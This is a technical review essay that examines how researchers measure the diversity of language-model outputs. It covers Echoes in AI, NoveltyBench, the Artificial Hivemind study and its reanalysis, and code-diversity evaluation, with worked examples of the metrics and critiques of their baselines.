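One-word labels for genre and narrative structure capture little of what happens in a story. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) looked at events directly in *Echoes in AI*. In their opening example, GPT-4 continues a short story by Kafka in which a man asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman says to take the second left, and in 16 he mentions a bakery.

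To measure such repetition, Xu and colleagues divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words. They cut the story after segment j and have a model write 20 new continuations from that point. GPT-4 then checks whether each continuation contains an event similar to the one in a later segment i, ignoring details such as names. If p_ij is the fraction that do, the segment's score is

SG_i = −Σ_j λ^j ln p_ij / Σ_j λ^j, summed over all cuts before segment i

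With λ at 0.9, repetition counts for more when the model had seen less of the story. High scores mean unusual events.

On 50 Reddit prompts and 50 television episode summaries, human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Llama's stories scored almost as low when GPT-4 wrote the continuations (0.6 and 1.6 points higher on the two datasets, whereas human stories scored more than 6 points higher). The two models therefore repeat each other's plots as well as their own.

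The size of the gap depends heavily on how the score treats events that never recur. An event that appears in one of 20 continuations scores −ln(1/20) = 3.0. The logarithm is undefined for an event that appears in none, so Xu and colleagues apparently replaced zero with one in a million, which would produce the 13.82 in the paper's printed example. The average therefore mostly reflects how many segments have no match. Xu and colleagues also sampled the continuations with a top-p of 0.5, which probably increases repetition.

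GPT-4's judgments of whether two events were similar agreed well with people's. On a small sample of 20 pairs of segments, their correlation with the average of four human judges was 0.85, much higher than for embedding similarity (0.50) or self-BLEU (0.33).

A more serious limitation is that Xu and colleagues compared human stories only with model continuations, so people could repeat one another's plots and still score well as long as models wrote something else. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) avoids this problem by including two human stories and two stories from each of ten models for each of 44 prompts. A judge decides which of two stories is closer in narrative to a third. When one of the two had the same source as the third, the judge chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but only 30.8%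 of the time for people. The automatic judge behind these figures agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

D K and Hatzel also had models take turns writing stories. The prompt showed each model all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and told it to make the next one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but in most cases they still resembled each other more than they resembled other models' stories. D K and Hatzel conclude that the prompt barely improved diversity. But their measure is relative, so if all the stories became less alike by the same amount, the judge could make the same choices as before. The prompt may therefore have helped more than the result suggests.

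They left out the Olmo 3 base model because it did not write coherent stories and kept exceeding the word limit. Xu and colleagues did not test a base model either. The evidence of repeated plots therefore shows how much less chat models vary their plots than human writers do, and human writers may vary theirs more or less than a base model does.

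## NoveltyBench: counting answers a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. This test of functional equivalence applies to any open-ended request, whereas labels such as a character's name or a setting apply only to stories. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer, so a prompt that varied only the names should not raise the score.

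### Prompts and annotated pairs

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 100 of which Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote. This curated set covers random choices (rolling an imaginary 20-sided die), factual questions with many correct answers (a capital city in Africa), creative writing (a riddle) and opinions (the best car of 2023). The eight authors also answered each curated prompt once, which gives a human baseline. Since they all work or study at the same institution, they expect a broader group to give more varied answers.

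The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Most real requests don't call for varied answers, so GPT-4o selected those that do. In a check of 100 prompts, its selections matched human labels 85% of the time.

People cannot label every pair of answers that a benchmark produces, so the team annotated 1,100 pairs and used 1,000 of them to fine-tune DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, to judge whether two answers are equivalent. On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human label 79% of the time, according to the main text. An appendix gives 71%, but both report the same F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), 0.811. That score is possible with 21 errors in 100 pairs but not with 29, so 79% is probably correct.

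### From pairs to classes

The classifier compares two answers at a time, so a separate procedure groups the answers into classes. It takes the answers in order and uses the classifier to compare each one with a randomly chosen member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does.

Because pairwise verdicts can be inconsistent, the count can depend on the order of the answers, as three invented jokes show:

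- **Mugging:** Why did the coffee call the police? It got mugged.
- **Combined:** A coffee got mugged, but the police had no grounds for an arrest.
- **Grounds:** The judge freed the espresso because there were no grounds to hold it.

Suppose that the classifier matches the combined joke with each of the others, because it shares a pun with both, but finds the mugging and grounds jokes different from each other. If the combined joke comes last, the other two are already in separate classes, so the count is two. In any other order, the first two jokes share a class, and the program compares the last joke with one of them at random, so the count is one or two with equal probability. The average over all six orders is 1.67.

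With a different rule, the count would always be one if any chain of matches formed a class, or always two if an answer had to match every member of a class. A better classifier would not entirely remove the problem, because the definition can depend on order. Someone who has read the combined joke gains little from the mugging joke, but someone who read the mugging joke first still gets a new pun from the combined one.

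### The two scores

The first score, distinct_k, is the number of classes among k answers to the same prompt. It takes frequency into account only indirectly. If the answers are independent and class c has probability p_c, then

expected distinct_k = Σ [1 − (1 − p_c)^k], summed over all classes

The expected distinct_10 is 1.4 for a model that tells one joke 96% of the time and four others 1% of the time each, and 4.5 for a model that tells all five equally often.

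The formula also shows that the share of diversity retained depends on the number of samples. Suppose a base model gives 100 different answers equally often and its chat model gives five. With ten samples, the expected counts of different answers are 9.6 and 4.5, so the chat model retains 47% of the base model's score. With 100 samples, the counts are 63.4 and 5.0, and the share falls to 8%. A small sample misses most of the base model's range because the score can't exceed the number of samples, k.

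The second score, utility_k, includes quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, called patience, and gains nothing from an answer equivalent to an earlier one:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i, summed over i from 1 to k

Here new_i is 1 if answer i starts a new class and 0 otherwise, and u_i is the answer's quality. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues set p at 0.8. They obtain u_i from a reward model and convert its output to a 1-to-10 scale calibrated to GPT-4's ratings of other text.

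For example, suppose a model gives five answers in the classes A, A, B, A and C, with qualities 8, 8, 6, 8 and 5. The table shows the quality that counts at each position, both for this order and for the same answers in the order A, B, C, A, A.

| Position | Weight | A, A, B, A, C | A, B, C, A, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.152 | 0 | 0 |
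| 5 | 0.122 | 5 | 0 |
| distinct_5 | | 3 | 3 |
| utility_5 | | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The second order scores higher because an impatient user sees the new answers sooner. When the samples are independent, their order is random, and its effect should mostly average out over many prompts.

### Scores of chat models

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from 20 chat models at a temperature of 1. The table lists most of the models, from smallest to largest within each family.

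| Family | Models | distinct_10 | utility_10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B | 6.74, 5.10, 5.24, 2.49, 3.20 | 2.81, 3.24, 3.76, 2.87, 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 5.66, 3.25, 3.03 | 4.63, 3.93, 3.77 |
| Command R | R7B, R, R+ | 3.58, 2.68, 2.79 | 3.35, 2.98, 3.08 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro | 2.83, 2.81, 2.25 | 3.20, 3.17, 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | mini, full | 2.65, 2.88 | 3.11, 3.27 |
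| Claude 3.5 | Haiku, Sonnet | 1.94, 1.76 | 2.50, 2.36 |

Larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers, but GPT-4o gave slightly more than GPT-4o mini, and the largest Llama model gave more than the 70-billion-parameter one. The Llama models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so differences in training may explain part of the apparent effect of size.

The models rank differently on the two scores. The smallest Llama had the most distinct answers but a lower utility than GPT-4o, because its answers were worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility of 2.36 is close to the 2.24 that a model would get by repeating one perfect answer ten times.

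These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. The table is therefore better evidence of a general pattern than of how current models rank.

### The effect of prompts

For the three strategies below, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues collected eight answers to each curated prompt from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro:

- **Paraphrased prompts:** each call words the request differently.
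- **System prompt:** a standing instruction tells the model to give every user a novel answer.
- **In-context regeneration:** a multi-turn prompt in which the user keeps asking for a different answer.

Paraphrasing and the system prompt helped only slightly. With in-context regeneration, all three models produced roughly as many distinct answers as the eight human authors, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the humans on utility.

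However, a model can match the human count without answering as people do. The eight people answered independently, and some gave the same answer. Two rolled a 20 on the imaginary die, and two named Maryam Mirzakhani as a winner of the Fields Medal. Eight rolls of a fair 20-sided die give 6.7 different numbers on average, whereas a model that avoids its earlier rolls gives eight. The count also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. In the paper's examples of ordinary sampling, GPT-4o rolled 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13, four different numbers from a narrow part of the range.

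In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested paraphrasing again with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their baseline prompt already asked for a diverse answer. They also tried higher temperatures and a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and derive its answer from that string. The scores are for eight answers to each curated prompt.

| Method | distinct_8 | utility_8 |
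|---|---|---|
| Request for diversity, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 5.03 | 5.52 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Random string | 6.19 | 5.92 |

Paraphrasing raised the count by 20%, but raising the temperature to 1.0 raised it almost as much and gave higher utility. The original benchmark already used a temperature of 1, which may be why paraphrasing added little there. The effect of paraphrasing also varied with the type of request. It raised the count from 4.14 to 5.86 for product recommendations but lowered it slightly, from 6.07 to 5.93, for random choices.

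A large percentage gain can mean few additional answers when the starting count is low. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that conditioning models on added context raised GPT-4o mini's count of distinct answers by 28%. GPT-4o mini gave 2.65 distinct answers out of ten in the original study, so a gain of that size would bring it to only about 3.4.

### Scores of base models

None of the 20 models in the original study was a base model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a base-model comparison for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They drew ten answers to each of a set of open-ended WildChat requests and grouped the answers using NoveltyBench's clustering.

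| Model | Distinct answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 2.58 | 7.62 |

Under direct prompting, the chat model retained 32% of the base model's count of different answers, or 22% after subtracting the minimum of one from both counts. But the base model's answers were so poor that few users would want its diversity back in this form. If the quality scores follow NoveltyBench's scale from 1 to 10, ten different base-model answers of average quality would have a utility of 1.28, compared with 1.71 for a single chat-model answer of average quality repeated ten times.

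Some of the 8.13 classes may also not be answers, because each off-task continuation is likely to start a new class. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show how far poor text can raise the count. They fine-tuned six models on two datasets with several training objectives. Models trained with one objective, λ-PR, had the highest distinct_10 scores in the study, between 9.1 and 10.0 distinct answers out of ten, but their utility was only 1.0 to 1.3.

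Their results with standard fine-tuning are more useful as a reference for chat models. After training on Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with answers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave 6.5 distinct answers with a utility of 4.2. Training on the UltraFeedback data instead gave 7.6 distinct answers but a utility of 2.9. These models could write at most 64 tokens per answer and received only the curated prompts, so their scores are not directly comparable with the main table. Utility had a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points across the 100 prompts, which gives a standard error of up to about 0.26, so small differences in average utility are unreliable.

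Wang and colleagues also found a way to use the base model's variety while avoiding some of its poor answers. Their method selects either the base or the chat model to generate each word. In one version, it selects the base model when that model's most likely next token has a low probability, a sign that several continuations are plausible. Across three open-ended tasks, the best version improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternatives that need no retraining. Those alternatives included paraphrased prompts and in-context regeneration, which suggests that such prompting does not recover all of the base model's useful variety, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

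### Reliability of the classifier

An accuracy of 79% on single pairs can lead to large errors in the count, because each answer is compared several times. If every verdict had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, ten different answers would form only 5.5 classes on average, since one false match is enough to merge an answer into an existing class. Ten equivalent answers would form about two classes instead of one.

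The real errors can't be spread that evenly, or the λ-PR models could not have scored close to ten. The classifier apparently rarely merges unrelated texts, so most of its mistakes probably involve answers that are similar but not identical. Chat models produce many such answers, so their counts may be less reliable than those of base models. Errors in these counts carry over into the share of diversity retained.

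The human labels are also uncertain. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues credit one author with annotating the pairs and do not report agreement between annotators, so the classifier's accuracy may mostly reflect how well it reproduces one person's view of which answers are worth reading. If two people would disagree on a fifth of the pairs, 79% is about the best accuracy to expect from a classifier. The test is also small, which gives the accuracy a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Because the annotated answers came from chat models, the classifier had no examples of the irrelevant or incoherent text that base models often produce.

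Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that the original classifier could process only 512 tokens, fewer than many stories contain. They trained a replacement on the same annotations using ModernBERT, a newer model that accepts 8,192 tokens. The replacement agreed with the human labels on 78 of the 100 held-out examples, compared with 79 for the original. It can read long answers in full, but this test does not show that it judges them as well as short ones.

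Li and colleagues asked two larger language models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, whether answers were equivalent. Both matched the human labels less often than the small trained classifiers. The test used only one prompt, and both models are now old, so a current model might do better.

Li and colleagues also used their classifier to reward diversity during reinforcement learning. The table compares the resulting models with the original chat models and with models trained only for quality. The last column gives distinct-4, a lexical score.

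| Model | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Trained for quality | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Trained for quality and diversity | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B chat | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| Trained for quality | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| Trained for quality and diversity | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Training the smaller model for quality cut its number of distinct answers by three fifths but hardly changed its lexical score. In the larger model, the number of distinct answers fell while the lexical score rose.

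The gains from rewarding diversity are harder to interpret, because the reward and the benchmark rely on the same human annotations. A model could learn to produce differences that the classifier detects but a user would not value. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the name of a single shop to buy a leather wallet from and says no explanation is needed. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training for diversity, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons each time. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, but this user would gain nothing from the second.

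## Metaphors about time: reworded prompts and the number of ideas

NoveltyBench uses a classifier trained on human labels to decide whether two answers differ. A simpler rule treats two answers as the same if their embeddings are similar enough. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embedding similarity to argue that chat models repeat both themselves and one another, and that only training can fix this. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed that evidence and tested whether rewording a request makes the answers more varied. Rewording considerably increased diversity as measured by embeddings, but hardly changed the measured number of ideas.

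### Two clusters or one dominant metaphor

The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues is a chart of 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of 25 models. They embedded each metaphor and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They describe the result as "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

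A two-dimensional chart leaves out most of the variation. Jiang and colleagues gave Schaeffer and colleagues the answers of 43 open models from the same project. In that set, the two main directions account for only 18% to 19% of the variance. With their main settings, three methods of clustering the full embeddings give 42, 5 and 4 groups, so none of these numbers can be taken as a count of ideas.

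Recording what each answer compares time to is more direct. Schaeffer and colleagues had the language model Claude Fable 5 do this for the answers from the 43 open models and for 750 new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An answer can contain more than one comparison.

| Comparison | 43 open models | 15 newer models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
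| Weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |

To check the labels, a separate instance of Claude labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. Its labels for whether a river was present matched the earlier ones for 98 answers in one set and all 100 in the other.

The description of two clusters is therefore wrong, but correcting it doesn't make the models look more varied, because one dominant metaphor is a narrower range than two equally common ones. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but argue that the rare alternatives matter because a prompt could bring them out.

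Most of those alternatives come from answers that offer several metaphors at once. In the newer set, 132 of the 750 answers did this, all from five of the models. The effective number is 6.2 when every comparison in every answer is counted, but 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% of which used a river. Of the 37 comparisons in the whole set, 26 never occurred in a single-metaphor answer. This suggests that list prompting would be a good way to get more of the rare metaphors.

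Models' metaphors about time are also unusually similar to one another. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the same 15 models for metaphors about 11 other topics, including love, food and the Internet. The average similarity between two answers by the same model was 0.854 for time, the highest of the 12 topics, and 0.741 for food, the lowest.

### How similar different ideas are

The wider claim does not depend on metaphors. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average cosine similarity between answers exceeded 0.8. Pairs of answers to different requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2.

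0.8 looks extreme against that reference level because two answers to different requests share neither a subject nor a format. Any writer who stays on topic would score well above 0.2. A better reference is a pair of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs among the answers of the 43 open models in two ways. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 assigned each of 100 answers to one core idea. For 50 requests, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, and pairs from different clusters counted as different ideas. The clustering is partly circular because it uses the same embeddings as the similarity score, so the pairs labelled by Claude are better evidence. The last row of the table gives the figures that Jiang and colleagues report for answers by the same model.

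| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, same model | not given | 81% | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over ten ideas, so 10% of pairs share an idea and 90% combine different ideas. If 20% of the pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, they make up 18% of all pairs. Even if every pair that shares an idea also exceeded 0.8, 64% of the pairs above the threshold (18 out of 28) would combine different ideas.

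Raising the threshold would help only partly, because the similarity scores of pairs that share an idea overlap with those of pairs that do not. Given one pair of each kind, the pair that shares an idea has the higher similarity about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Human ratings also show the limits of embedding similarity. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 90 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, with three ratings per pair. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form. Over all pairs, embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder raised the correlation to 0.61. The word-overlap scores BLEU and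 ROUGE-L also did better than embedding similarity, at 0.54 and 0.53. With only 90 pairs, the order of these measures is uncertain, but none of them is close to accurate enough to replace human raters.

### The similarity that remains

The better reference level does not explain all of the similarity. Similarity exceeded 0.8 for 61% of comparisons between answers by the same model, against 32% or 20% for answers with different ideas.

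If these figures are comparable, they imply substantial repetition. Let q be the share of a model's pairs that express the same idea, and f the share of different-idea pairs above 0.8. Even if every same-idea pair exceeds 0.8, then

0.61 = q + (1 − q) · f

If f is 0.20, q is 51%, and if f is 0.32, q is 43%. If some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, q is higher. Two equally common ideas would give a q of 50%, so the remaining similarity is about what a model with two main ideas per request would produce.

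That estimate is rough because the two sets of pairs differ in other ways. The different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, so most combine answers from two models, while the 61% describes answers from a single model. A model's habits of phrasing could make even its different ideas look alike, and q would then be lower. Jiang and colleagues also call the 61% a share of response pairs, but they present similar results as averages per request, so the figure may not describe individual pairs.

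The evidence for similarity between models has a less certain baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers of all 25 models, selected the 50 that were most alike, and found that these came from about eight models on average. If no model's answers resembled another's, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. The observed eight is between these two values, and nobody has measured how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 people wrote independently.

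### The case for retraining

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to come "at the model training level". They base this on results with min-p, a sampling method that discards tokens whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With min-p and a temperature of 2.0, most similarities stayed above 0.7.

We can conclude little about other methods from that result. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p may not increase diversity, since it showed no advantage over ordinary sampling in the human ratings its developers collected. Jiang and colleagues also tested no changes to training.

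Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and 42 models answered every version 20 times. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. Paraphrasing therefore added little variety, as in the original NoveltyBench experiment. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request, so this result does not rule out that prompts asking for something less usual would add more.

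### Effective rank

To measure the effect of such prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues used mean pairwise distance and two scores that count directions of variation. One of these, effective rank, starts from the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which describes how they scatter around their average. If λ₁ to λ_d are its eigenvalues and pᵢ is λᵢ divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

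Effective rank uses the same formula as the Vendi score, but first subtracts the average embedding and rescales the eigenvalues to add up to 1. It therefore depends on how many directions the answers vary in, but not on how far apart the answers are.

The effective rank doesn't reflect how different the answers are from one another, as the coffee jokes show. With the illustrative similarities used earlier, the Vendi score was 1.7 for set A (one joke in five wordings) and 2.9 for set B (five jokes in one template). All pairs within a set were equally similar. When that is true of n answers that are not identical, the covariance matrix has n − 1 equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, so the effective rank is 4 for both sets. A set of two unrelated jokes, each repeated word for word, would vary in only one direction and score 1, a quarter of the score for one joke in five wordings.

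The two measures also rank metaphors about time differently. Time is the least varied of the 12 topics within each model by mean pairwise distance, but the second most varied by effective rank. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the answers stay close to the river metaphor but differ from it in many small ways. New wording alone can therefore increase effective rank.

### Five ways to reword the request

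The plain request was "Write a metaphor about" followed by the topic. Schaeffer and colleagues compared it with five rewordings, all chosen before they saw any results:

- Ask for a "creative" metaphor.
- Ask for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés.
- Ask for inspiration from an unexpected domain.
- Tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery.
- Tell the model to consider which metaphor most language models would write, then do something different.

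Each of the 15 newer models, which include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave 50 answers to every version of the prompt for all 12 topics, for a total of 54,000 answers.

All five rewordings raised the average effective rank and mean pairwise distance, within each model and across the pooled answers. The poet prompt had the largest effect. Its answers were about a quarter shorter than those to the plain request, so longer text can't explain the increase.

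To test whether the answers also contained more ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 sort answers to the plain request, the poet prompt and the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor by their core idea. It sorted 100 answers for each topic and prompt, drawn from all 15 models, then did the same with another sample.

| Measure, averaged over topics | Plain request | Poet prompt | Change |
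|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, within a model | 17.4 | 28.9 | +66% |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |
| Mean pairwise distance, all models pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 | +30% |
| Effective number of ideas, all models pooled | 3.34 | 3.99 | +19% |
| Share of the most common idea (classified answers) | 48% | 34% | −14 points |

The instruction to avoid the usual metaphor gave almost the same results for ideas, with an effective number of 3.97 and a 35% share for the most common idea. Neither prompt's increase in the number of ideas was statistically significant (p ≥ 0.39). The share of answers that Claude could not assign to any listed idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

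The rewordings made each model repeat itself less, but they did little to move the models' typical answers further apart. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings and measured the distances between these averages. The distances rose by 4% when the prompt asked for an unexpected domain and fell by 3% to 12% with the other four rewordings.

### New wording or new ideas

The prompts may have mainly changed the wording. A poet prompt invites unusual vocabulary, but an answer that uses it to describe time as a river still relies on the river metaphor. Such rewording would sharply raise effective rank and leave the number of ideas about the same. It would also produce more unclassifiable answers if the labels no longer fitted familiar metaphors once they were reworded. NoveltyBench gives this interpretation some support, because a standing instruction to be novel barely raised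 its count of distinct answers.

Alternatively, the prompts may have produced new ideas that the count missed. Claude's list included an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it, so no count could exceed ten. If a prompt replaced a common metaphor with many rare ones, most of the new ideas would end up among the unclassifiable answers.

The invented example below shows how much this could matter. The numbers are close to the published averages.

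| 100 answers | Plain request | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for each listed idea | 40, 20, 10, 10 | 20, 14, 12, 10 |
| Unclassified answers | 20 | 44 |
| Effective number, listed ideas only | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Effective number if each unclassified answer is a new idea | 7.9 | 22.4 |

We can't tell from the published figures whether the unclassified answers are new ideas or familiar ones in unusual language. The rewording nearly tripled the effective number of ideas if each of these answers is a new idea, but changed little if they are familiar ones.

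The significance test cannot settle the question either. It is a sign test, which counts only whether the number of ideas rose or fell on each topic, not by how much. With 12 topics, a p-value of 0.39 corresponds to a rise on eight, and significance would have required a rise on at least ten. Even if a prompt raised the number of ideas on three quarters of all topics, a sample of 12 would give a significant result only about 39% of the time, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

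The fall in the most common idea's share is better evidence of a change in content. With the poet prompt, that share dropped from 39% to 18% of all answers. It fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of topic and sample and tied in the other. Part of this drop follows automatically from the larger number of unclassifiable answers, but the share also fell among the answers that Claude classified. The prompts probably led models away from their most common metaphor, but it is unknown how many other metaphors they used instead.

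In the analysis of rivers and weavers, Claude recorded every comparison, even one that occurred only once. Labelling the answers to the reworded requests in the same way could show whether the unclassifiable ones contain new comparisons or more rivers. The ideas should also be counted separately for each model, but the existing count has only six or seven answers per model for each topic and prompt, which is too few to show whether an individual model repeats itself.

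### Missing baselines

Neither study included a base model, so neither could show whether rewording restores base-model diversity. Jiang and colleagues list testing models without instruction training as future work.

There is no human baseline either. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might also choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowd workers for three requests but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

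### Changes from 2024 to 2026

The 15 newer models had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on the plain metaphor requests, which is consistent with the older results from Jiang and colleagues. Newer models apparently still have the problem, although the requests and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

Qiu and colleagues examined change over time with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. They compared 15 models from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more by most of these measures. The distance between a model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and decreased on 17 of them. But newer models also resembled one another less by most measures, as the distance between different models' answers changed significantly on 21 and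 increased on 14 of those.

Many of the 25 measures concern form, such as the use of lists and headings or the way an answer opens, so together they measure ideas only indirectly. Several overlap, so the 17 decreases are not all independent findings. The trend is across successive releases, so it does not show whether the gap between chat models and their base models has grown.

By embedding similarity alone, however, the models became more alike. Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 models, including these 15, using a ratio that is 1 when two models' answers are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random pairs. The ratio was 0.91 with embeddings and 0.34 with BLEU. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words, much as the Olmo 3 chat models did within their own answers. But the random pairs are mostly answers to different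 requests, an undemanding baseline that Jiang and colleagues also used. Without that baseline, the embeddings show a clearer difference between models. The average distance was 0.101 between answers by the same model and 0.176, or 74% more, between answers by different models.

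## Differences in quality: whether invalid outputs count as diversity

The rewording experiments compared chat models, which nearly always give a usable answer, but base models often drift off the task. This can raise both embedding distances and counts of distinct answers. Much of a base model's measured diversity could therefore come from failed answers, which no user would want a prompt to restore. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and notes that random tokens would be as diverse as possible but useless.

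### Sixteen samples scored in different ways

Suppose a base model and its chat model are each asked for a joke about coffee 16 times. Eight of the base model's outputs are jokes, using five puns that occur 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. The other eight have nothing in common with the jokes or with each other. The chat model writes 15 jokes, using four puns that occur 8, 4, 2 and 1 times, and one output that is not a joke. The distance between two outputs is 0 if they share a pun and 1 otherwise.

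| Measure | Base | Chat | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, all outputs | 0.98 | 0.71 | 73% |
| Classes among all 16 outputs | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Different valid jokes per 16 samples | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Different jokes in a draw of 8 valid ones | 5 | 3.3 | 66% |

The last row uses equal-sized draws. Fifteen jokes have more chances to include a rare pun than eight do, so a fair comparison takes the same number of valid jokes from each model. If a model has n valid answers, n_c of which express idea c, then the expected number of ideas in a random draw of m answers is

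expected ideas = Σ [1 − C(n − n_c, m) / C(n, m)], summed over all ideas

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the chat model's four puns, the terms are 1.00, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.53, which add up to 3.3.

The third row is useful for a user who reads all 16 outputs and wants to know how many good jokes they contain. The fourth row shows whether the good jokes have become less varied. The first two rows mix both questions with the variety of the failures, and eight of the base model's 13 classes are not jokes.

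### Testing programs by running them

A quality gate counts only valid outputs, so it requires a test of validity. Shypula and colleagues had models write programs, whose validity can be tested without a judge. They adapted 108 competition problems so that each prompt gave only the format of the input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asked for any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt.

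A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two valid programs count as the same if their results match on every test input. One program that squares a number and another that adds up the first N odd numbers are therefore the same for positive whole numbers, although their code differs. With K programs per prompt,

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / K

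The bar for validity is low, since a function that always returns zero would pass. Shypula and colleagues compare the type of each result as well as its value, so a program that returns 4 and one that returns 4.0 would count as different, though users may not care about that difference. Two programs could also be wrongly counted as the same if they differ only on inputs that the tests leave out.

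The study covers 19 models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. It compares each post-trained model with its own base model on the same three prompts, two of which include worked examples. The table shows effect sizes for programs, measured as the difference between the two groups' means in standard deviations. Positive values mean the second group scored higher. The lexical score is expectation-adjusted distinct for four-token sequences, and the neural score uses embeddings from a model trained on code.

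| Comparison | Effective semantic | Lexical | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | +1.36 | +0.21 | −0.42 |
| Base to DPO | +1.10 | −1.68 | −2.37 |
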